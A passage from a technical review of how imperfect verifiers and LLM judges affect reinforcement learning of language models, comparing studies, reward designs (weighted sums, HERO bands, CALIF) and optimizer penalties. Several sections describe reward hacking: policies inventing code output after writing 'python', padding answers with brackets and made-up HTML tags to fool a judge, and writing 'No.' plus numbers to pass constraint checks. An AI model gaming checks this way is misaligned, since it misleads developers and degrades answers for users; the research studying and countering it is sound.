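Random errors also produce updates that contain no information. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers will accept at least one of them 83% of the time, and training then reinforces whichever answers the judge happened to accept. These updates cancel out over many groups, but a short run may not have enough groups.

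### Random errors in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of reward errors in training on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their reward was the pass rate on each problem's three tests. In their main runs, with Qwen3-8B, they inverted all the results in a group together with some probability, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They redrew the errors each time the policy returned to a problem, and they scored the trained models with the real results.

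Without errors, the trained models passed 89.0% of the tests on average. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered this by less than 1 point, and inverting 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. This fits the simple model, in which inverting a share $q$ of the groups leaves $1-2q$ of the signal, or 60% at $q = 0.2$ and 20% at $q = 0.4$. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 test problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

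Few real judges would invert the rewards for a whole group, and this error was among the least harmful that Plesner and colleagues tried. The table shows the share of tests passed at the end of training when they introduced errors in four ways, each at a rate of 10%.

| Errors at a rate of 10% | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Invert all results of a group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
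| Invert one test's results for the whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Invert all results of one program | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Invert each result separately | 85.2% | 86.4% |

All four kinds of error have the same effect on a program's expected reward. But inverting a whole group either preserves or reverses the order of its programs, while separate errors can scramble it. Most of the rows with errors come from one or two runs, so the differences are uncertain, but the 20% tolerance may not extend to errors that affect programs individually.

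Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge that read each program and predicted its results. Training against a judge with 30 billion parameters gave a final score of 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% after about 40 steps and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one more often predicted a pass where the program failed. The smaller judge may have done so much worse because its errors were not random, but one run per judge is not enough to establish the cause.

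### Errors that depend on the answer

The earlier judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of the policy's answers are right, the mean reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. But the judge might accept 60% of the wrong answers that follow some rare pattern, such as a particular closing phrase.

| Answer | Chance that the judge accepts it | Average advantage before normalization |
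|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, with the pattern | 0.60 | +0.33 |
| Wrong, without the pattern | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Training makes the pattern more likely even though every answer that follows it is wrong. The pattern is rare at first, so it hardly affects $f$, and measuring $t - f$ before training would still give about 0.7. If the pattern spreads to half of all answers while the share of correct answers stays at 10%, the mean reward rises to 0.47 and $f$ rises from 0.20 to 0.42.

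The pattern loses its advantage once honest answers are right often enough, as happened on the easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Here the threshold is 57%. A pattern that the judge always accepts keeps its advantage however often honest answers are right, because it receives a higher reward than a right answer does.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how reward errors affect training by adding them to an exact check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. Error-free rewards raised accuracy on this task from about 20% to 90%.

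| Error in the check | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones at random | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX notation | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Rises after a long delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts every answer that contains "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
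| Accepts every answer that contains "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Even with extreme false negatives, the policies could learn arithmetic once they had found a way around the rule that caused them. When the check rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

False positives did lasting damage because they removed the differences in reward that the policy needed to improve. When the check accepted approximate answers, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the rewards within each group were nearly all equal. The two keywords had different effects because the policy used them differently. It put "Certainly" in front of a mostly correct calculation, but with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

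The overall error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, led to worse results than accepting both, even though it halved the range of wrong answers accepted. The effect was especially strong for OLMo. The one-sided checks probably did more damage because they pushed the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating.

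Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases as triggers, each of which appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers. The more common phrases led to collapse if they correlated with worse answers and to a plateau if they correlated with better ones. Rarer phrases that correlated with better answers spread, but those that correlated with worse answers became less frequent and did no harm.

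That last result doesn't fit the calculation above, in which any pattern with an above-average reward becomes more common. The calculation treats the pattern as separate from everything else the policy writes. In a real model, rewarding right answers also makes the kinds of text that accompany wrong ones less likely, and for a rare phrase this effect may outweigh the undeserved reward. But the strings that Lyu and colleagues planted show that rare patterns don't always disappear.

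Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact check on one training step in ten mostly restored the accuracy lost to plateaus. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step.

### Wrong reference answers

An accurate rule also gives wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. It then rejects every right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake. If half of the references in a dataset are wrong, the rule still accepts about half of all right answers and perhaps only a few wrong ones, so the average $t - f$ over the dataset is well above zero. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and on half of the problems the reward favors answers that repeat the mistake over right ones.

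In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose reference answers they had replaced with the untrained model's own mistakes. The model's average reward was about 2.5 times as high as with correct reference answers, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its accuracy was no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A model trained with random integers as reference answers scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

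Zhu and Kang also examined 600 database-query tasks from a public training set and found human errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors and trained five models on both versions. The table compares these results with those for other kinds of error.

| Error | Rate | Policy and task | Length of training | Accuracy compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted results for a whole group | 20% | Qwen3-8B, short programs | 260 steps | less than 1 point lower |
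| Random acceptance of wrong answers | 20% | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 500 steps | similar at the end |
| Acceptance of answers with "python" | varies with the policy | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 500 steps | near zero at the end |
| Wrong reference answers | 10% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 3 passes | 1.5 points lower |
| Wrong reference answers | 100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 3 passes | 9.8 points lower |
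| Human errors in reference queries | 62% | five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters | 10 passes | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

The results for low error rates conflict less than the titles "good enough" and "destructive" suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points from 10% wrong references, which would fit within Plesner and colleagues' confidence interval for 20% inverted groups. They disagree more about which errors to expect in practice. Zhu and Kang argue that real errors recur on particular questions, so experiments that redraw the errors on every attempt make training look more robust than it is.

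The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the model, but the losses on database queries show that reward error can hurt even very large models. Longer training gives a policy time to recover from random errors, but it also gives systematic false positives more time to spread.

A developer who knows $t$ and $f$ can replace each reward $r$ with $(r-f)/(t-f)$, which has an expected value of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but GRPO's normalization cancels this change. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that two corrections based on error rates improved training under both artificial and real errors. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections with the true error rates and found no consistent gain.

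A correction that uses only error rates treats a harmless mistake the same as one that the policy can learn to cause. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to look for specific flaws in maths checks without anyone labelling answers. A program changes the meaning of a reference answer and then tests whether the check still accepts it. Every acceptance is certain to be a false positive.

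### Cheap judges on rubric tasks

The broadest evidence that imperfect judges can be good enough comes from tasks without an exact check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, where a judge decides which rubric criteria an answer meets. They screened 52 judges and selected 12 to use in training. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained policies.

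Agreement with the stronger models did not reliably identify the best judge for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F1) of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, had about the same score, but the resulting policy did worse than the untrained model. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, scored 0.54 and still improved the largest policy on these questions, but it made the smallest one worse.

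Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored, on average across all tasks, within 1 point of those trained with the best judge. Grading 1,000 medical answers with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the comparison is biased in Gemma's favor because Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing how its policies performed. They also didn't train policies with any of the three stronger models as the judge, so they can't tell whether a more expensive judge would have produced a better policy.

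These results are weak evidence about correctness on verifiable tasks, because the three stronger models are judges too. Two experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but the sample was small and covered only fixed answers. A policy can also exploit a bias that the training judge shares with the stronger models, as happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues did not run a dedicated test for such exploits or repeat their runs under controlled conditions.

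### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests can also make systematic errors, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two collections of software tasks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Zhang measured how such errors affect training. One set of models trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and another on roughly 105 automatically generated tests per task, with the same 250 tasks and settings for both. For the preregistered main comparison, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct five times with each reward, for 400 steps per run.

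About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger suites. On 292 new tasks graded with the larger suites, models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than models trained on the larger suites. The upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points, well below the preregistered margin of 1.5. This is good evidence against a large loss, but training raised scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a gap of 0.75 would be a sizeable part of the gain.

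The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same over 400 training steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong programs. Unlike the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment, a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on the next task, which probably limits how much a policy can gain from it.

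The weak tests still gave some harmful signals. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured only wrong programs. The tasks that cause these errors are easy to find before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count was a good predictor of which tasks would reward false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). About half of the false positives came from 18 tasks.

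The larger suite also misclassifies some programs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that only about 48% were actually wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The figure depends on how strictly one defines a wrong program, and it was 69% before Zhang revised the review rules.

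Better tests seem to matter more for larger models and harder problems. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) generates tests for TACO's contest problems, about 4,000 of which have five tests or fewer. For each problem, a language model writes one program that generates inputs and another that checks whether they obey the problem's limits. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. The best version of this method detected 93% of a set of model-written wrong programs, more than TACO's own tests did.

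Ye and colleagues report that training 7-billion-parameter models on these tests improved scores on standard benchmarks by 3 to 5% on average. This is much more than Zhang's 0.20 points, but the experiments differ in many ways. Contest problems leave more room for subtle errors than MBPP's short exercises. The new tests also catch programs that give correct answers but run too slowly, which tests with small inputs miss.

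### Gains from uninformative rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) casts doubt on whether a model's improvement after training on a flawed reward shows that the reward was informative. As Zhu and Kang describe the paper, models trained entirely on wrong reference answers gained up to 24 points on MATH-500 and came within 5 points of models trained on correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math also improved when its rewards were purely random.

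In the simple noise model, a random reward has $t = f$, so the policy should learn nothing on average. The improvement must therefore come from something other than information about correctness.

Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong reference answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the check had failed to recognize an equivalent form. After they removed these, training on wrong references did no better than rewarding the answer's format, which can raise a benchmark score just by teaching the model to put its answer where the grader looks for it.

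This does not explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on reference answers. Zhang attributes those gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a batch of answers can change each token's probability, often to about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1, but it can reach the lower one. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more downward than upward pushes on likely tokens, so the policy increasingly favours what it already tended to write. Accuracy rises if the policy's usual approach to a problem is better than its rarer ones.

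This would also explain why the effect depends on the model, since the model must already have learned useful behavior in earlier training. But the cause is not fully settled. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues mention both contamination and clipping in their summary of the follow-up work. Zhu and Kang's runs with random integers as reference answers don't settle it either, because a random integer almost never matches the model's answer, so those runs gave far fewer positive rewards than random rewards would.

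Training on a graded score should therefore have to beat training on a control reward, not just the untrained model. One option is to reward only the format, as Zhu and Kang did. A stricter control would shuffle the judge's scores among the answers in each group, so that the scores stay the same but no longer depend on the answers.

Comparing two rewards on the same policy, as Huang and colleagues did for a rule with and without a judge, is less vulnerable to this problem because gains unrelated to the reward's information should appear in both runs. Su and colleagues' word-overlap reward, an accidental control, did not improve their model, so not every reward would have produced the gain they saw under the strict rule.

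## How can a graded score be combined with the check?

Several designs for verifiable tasks use both a graded score and the check, and they differ in how much influence they give the score.

### Three designs on one group

Let $c$ be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $s$ be a judge's score between 0 and 1. A weighted sum, $r = c + \lambda s$, adds the score, weighted by $\lambda$, to every answer's reward. A gated bonus, $r = c(1 + \lambda s)$, adds it only for answers that pass. Score bands give passes and failures separate ranges of reward, such as 0.95 to 1.05 and −0.05 to 0.05, and the score determines where an answer falls within its range.

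The table gives the GRPO advantages for an invented group of five answers. Answer B passes but gets a low score from the judge, and answer C fails but gets a high one.

| Answer | Check | Score | Check alone | Sum, λ = 2 | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Gated bonus, λ = 0.5 | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.9 | +1.22 | +1.65 | +1.50 | +1.48 | +1.32 |
| B | pass | 0.2 | +1.22 | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.93 | +1.12 |
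| C | fail | 0.8 | −0.82 | +0.28 | −0.44 | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| D | fail | 0.4 | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.82 |
| E | fail | 0.1 | −0.82 | −1.33 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.91 |

With a weight of 2, training favours the failed answer C over answer B, which passed. If the weight $\lambda$ is below 1, every pass earns more than every failure, because a failure earns at most $\lambda$ (when $s$ is 1) and a pass earns at least 1 (when $s$ is 0).

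A failure can still get a positive advantage. Suppose one of eight answers passes the check with a score of 0, one failure scores 1 and the other six failures score 0. The mean reward is $(1+\lambda)/8$, so the failure with reward $\lambda$ is above average if $\lambda$ is greater than 1/7. In a group of $N$ answers, the threshold is $1/(N-1)$.

When every answer fails, each reward is $\lambda s$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. The judge's score alone then determines the advantages, however small its weight $\lambda$ is. If all five answers in the table had failed but kept their scores, A would get +1.32 and C +1.00, whether $\lambda$ were 0.5 or 0.005. The bands would produce the same advantages, because an answer's place in its band rises in proportion to its score. RLOO does not cancel $\lambda$, so its advantages would be a hundred times smaller at 0.005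 than at 0.5.

An answer that fools the judge can therefore become more common during training even if it never scores higher than an answer that passes. If it always fails the check but gets a judge score of 1, its reward is $\lambda$. An honest attempt that passes with probability $p$ and has an average judge score of 0.3 gets an average reward of $p + 0.3\lambda$, which is higher only if $p$ exceeds $0.7\lambda$. That threshold is 35% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.5% at $\lambda = 0.05$. A small weight therefore helps when comparing raw rewards, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the benefit on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward, which gives a failed attempt half of its progress score, has the same weakness in groups where nothing passes.

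The gated bonus avoids this problem because fooling the judge earns nothing unless the answer also passes the check. But groups in which every answer fails still get no signal, and providing one was the main reason for adding a graded score. A right answer that the check rejects for its notation also gets no credit. The bonus is useful mainly when the check is too lenient, because it can favour the better answers among those that pass.

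A developer can also use the two rewards one after the other. Li and colleagues switched from pass rates to pass/fail rewards partway through training, but the final scores were practically the same as with pass/fail rewards throughout.

### Scores within bands

*Hybrid Reinforcement* proposes a banded reward called HERO and explains the choice with a test of graders on 250 maths problems with awkward answers. The best of three rule-based checks accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. These figures imply that about a quarter of the answers it rejected were right. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, with a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A pass from the rule-based check is therefore reliable, but the answers it rejects include both right and wrong ones, which a reward model might be able to separate.

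HERO runs the rule on every answer in a group and splits the group into passes and failures. The reward model then scores all the answers. Within each of the two parts, HERO stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost exactly 1:

$$u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same check result, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An answer that fails the check gets the reward $-\alpha + 2\alpha u$, and one that passes gets $1 - \beta + 2\beta u$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.05 for training sets of problems that the rule can check easily and 0.1 for other training sets.

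The stretching discards the size of the gaps between scores, much as GRPO's division does. Failures in a group that all score between 0.30 and 0.34 still fill the whole lower band. The wider setting can also reinforce a failure in a group that contains a pass. For example, if the one pass among eight answers gets 0.9, one failure gets 0.1, and the other six get about −0.1, the mean is about 0.05, so the top failure is above average.

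HERO then multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that rises with the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, $\sigma_u$:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar{\sigma})}}$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the running average of this standard deviation over prompts, and $k$ sets how steeply the weight rises. The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for the weight, but the appendix gives 0.4 to 3. The weighting is meant to increase learning from prompts whose answers differ in quality, though scores may also vary because the reward model is unreliable on a prompt.

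As written, this step should have no effect under standard GRPO. Every answer to a prompt gets the same weight, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The weighting can work only if training applies it to the advantages after the division, as the passage's heading suggests, or omits the division.

The experiments used two small models, each trained on 2,000 problems from one of three sets. The "hard" set contains problems whose generated solutions had failed the rule, so it may include both difficult problems and ones with awkward answers. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks that a rule can grade and on two that GPT models graded against reference answers.

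| Model and training set | Rule-graded: reward model | Rule-graded: check | Rule-graded: HERO | Model-graded: reward model | Model-graded: check | Model-graded: HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
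| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% | 30.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6% | 35.4% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

HERO beats the check in all 12 comparisons, by 2.3 to 9.4 points, and the reward model by 1.7 to 11.7. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck, but the size of any one gain is uncertain. The reward model's results for Qwen3-4B on the hard and mixed sets are identical on all four rule-graded benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. The largest gains on the model-graded tests also depend heavily on one benchmark of 250 problems, HardVerify-Math. Qwen3-4B's score there rose from 61.0% with the check to 73.2% with HERO, but OctoThinker's fell from 31.6% to 28.4% after training on the easy set.

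Most of the benefit seems to come from grading the failures. On the easy set, Qwen3-4B scored 61.4% on the rule-graded benchmarks and 68.4% on the harder test when only the failures were graded and every pass earned the same reward. The comparison figures, 59.4% and 62.2%, are apparently for grading only the passes, which resembles a gated bonus and is barely better than the check alone. This fits the finding that a rule's failures include many right answers, but the benefit could also come from partly correct solutions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

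The plain weighted sum did much worse. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, it reached at most 58.7% on the rule-graded benchmarks and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, almost the same as the check alone. The comparison may be unfair to the sum, because AceMath's scores do not lie between 0 and 1. In one run, their average rose from below 5 to over 30. The description of the weighted sum does not mention rescaling. Without rescaling, a failure that scores 10 points more than a pass would still earn a higher reward than the pass, even with weights of 0.9 on the check and 0.1 on the score. The result shows that scale matters, but not how a properly scaled sum with a small $\lambda$ would perform.

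Training on the reward model alone could end in collapse. With training on the hard set, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150, while the reward kept rising. The table lists 79.6% on MATH-500 for this training, so its figures must come from earlier checkpoints. The reward model caused no such collapse on problems that the rule could check easily.

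### What the reward model could separate

*Hybrid Reinforcement* also measures how well the reward model separated passes from failures, using the answers from one training step on the easy set. It calculates AUROC for each group that contains both passes and failures. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92. In 56.8% of the groups, AUROC was at least 0.9, and in 13.7% it was between 0.4 and 0.6, about what random scores would give.

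HERO uses the reward model's scores to rank passes against passes and failures against failures, since the check already separates the two groups. AUROC across the pass/fail boundary doesn't measure either ranking, and it leaves out the groups in which everything failed, where the score has the most influence. A direct test would use human labels to see whether, among the answers the rule rejected, the right ones score higher than the wrong ones.

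Replacing AceMath's 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large hardly changed the results, although a larger model would presumably rank answers better. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the rule-graded benchmarks and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

### When the check covers only part of the task

HERO depends on passing responses being good answers, but on some tasks a response can pass the check and still be nearly useless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests that come with constraints, such as a required number of words, where a program checks only the constraints. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request without a constraint, three strong judges gave its response an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the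 model wrote "No." and the numbers 0 to 4. This passed the check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Training on the check makes such responses more common. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with the share of satisfied constraints as the reward. On average, the models went from satisfying the constraints on 27.0% of prompts to 44.9%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points.

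Other side effects are harder to notice because they lie outside the task. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports scores before and after the last stage of training, which used verifiable rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1% to 82.4% on a standard test of following constraints, and from 23.9% to 24.3% on kinds of constraint held back from development. Its average on six safety benchmarks fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. These changes are small, and some may be noise.

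Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, adds a small bonus based on how likely the response would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints. A frozen copy of the starting policy measures this likelihood as the average log-probability per token, $\ell$. Before training, the starting policy also writes two responses for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without, which provide a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is as follows.

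| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below $\ell_0$ | share of constraints satisfied |
| From $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$ | the same share, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above $\ell_1$ | 0 |

("Calibrated", the first part of the name, refers to these limits. The likelihood isn't a probability that the response is good.)

The limits are necessary because a policy can exploit likelihood too. When Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus that simply rose with likelihood, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The bonus was gated on satisfying at least one constraint, but a repetitive response can do that as easily as a good one. Removing only the lower limit from CALIF reduced quality to 2.16, and removing only the upper limit reduced it to 3.51.

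With both limits, the five configurations averaged 34.6% on constraints and 4.59 on quality. CALIF thus preserved quality but achieved only about 43% of the check's improvement in constraints. Much of the remaining improvement was probably not worth having, judging by the responses that produced it. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. The setting that kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98 raised constraint satisfaction by less than 1 point, while CALIF raised it by 6.6 points.

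Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with an LLM judge. In the judge version, a response that satisfies at least one constraint gets the 0.1 bonus if the judge scores it above the judge's average on the training data. The judge was either the starting policy or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Policy | Source of the bonus | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
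| Tülu 3 8B | Starting policy as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Starting policy as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints in all four comparisons, and the judges produced higher quality in three. The quality comparison favours the training judges because they used the same grading instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol. CALIF also had the best result on 15 of 18 measures from three other benchmarks, which score responses against lists of criteria. It takes less compute because it needs one pass through a model that is already in memory, while a judge has to write out its score. The thresholded bonus still worked with judges, since neither judged run showed the loss of quality that training on the check alone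 caused, even when a model judged its own responses.

A bonus of 0.1 is small next to the reward of 1 for the constraints, but Yoon and colleagues found that CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size they tried, from 0.001 to 1. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which makes the size of the bonus irrelevant when every response in the group satisfies the constraints.

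### Bonuses that cancel out

Theorists of reinforcement learning worked on a related problem long before language models. An agent that gets a bonus for approaching its goal may learn to approach it, retreat and approach again, collecting the bonus each time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without changing which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. For a move from state $x_t$ to state $x_{t+1}$, the bonus is

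$$F(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. An agent that retreats loses what it gained by approaching.

For a language model, a state can be the prompt together with the steps written so far. Over a solution with $N$ steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N \Phi(x_N) - \Phi(x_0)$$

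because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The initial potential $\Phi(x_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't favour one answer over another. The final potential can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore concludes that it has to be zero wherever an episode ends. His counterexample has one final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse state.

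Suppose a judge rates the prompt 0.3, the solution after one step 0.5 and the solution after two steps 0.8, and the solution ends with the third step. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of 0, the bonuses are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.3. If another solution goes wrong in its second step and its rating drops to 0.1, its bonuses are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, which also add up to −0.3. Every answer to the prompt gets the same total, so GRPO removes it when subtracting the group mean. Potential-based bonuses can therefore help only an algorithm that assigns credit to each step separately.

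Rewarding the quality of a finished answer means setting the final potential to the judge's score $s$. The total bonus is then $s - 0.3$, and subtracting the group mean leaves the same advantages as the weighted sum $c + s$. Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this reward. They also proved that any bonus outside the guarantee may change the best policy without further assumptions about the task. The bound $\lambda < 1$ relies on one such assumption, that the check gives only two rewards, one point apart.

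Both guarantees apply to the best possible policy, but neither ensures that training reaches it. When the policy can't yet solve a problem, the highest reward it can get under a weighted sum may come from the wrong answer that the judge overrates most.

### A remedy in the optimizer

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can change how training responds to it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy loses most of it. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward for parameters $\theta$, their method maximizes

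$$J(\theta) - \kappa\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply.

The algorithm first calculates the gradient on a batch of answers. It then shifts the parameters slightly along this gradient and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows the direction in which the gradient is growing, and the algorithm adjusts the update away from that direction. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

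Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two rewards. The first combined a rule for correctness with a rule for format. The second replaced the correctness rule with a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 given the reference answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
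|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger policy ended up far worse than it started. The gradient penalty prevented this collapse and worked better than a KL penalty, but the rule still produced more accurate policies at both sizes, even without a penalty. Adding the gradient penalty to the rules gained about 3 to 4 points, which is the more relevant result for a developer who has a rule. Without it, the 0.5B policy focused on the format, the easier part of its reward.

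The method could also provide a warning, because the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. The theory behind it is less secure than these results, because it assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, and changing one digit can make a maths answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that the penalty could favour an exploit on a broad, flat peak, though they saw no such case. A judge that accepts an empty response on most prompts, in almost any wording, might have such a peak.

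## Does calibrating the judge produce a better model?

A developer can also correct the judge's calibration before training on its scores, without changing the optimizer. The correction requires few resources and usually makes the scores better probability estimates. It is much less clear whether the correction makes the trained model more accurate, because none of the studies below trained a policy on the same judge's scores with and without it.

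### Fitting the correction

Suppose a judge has scored some answers, and a check or a person has labelled each one right or wrong. Platt scaling turns the judge's raw score $p$ into the reward

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

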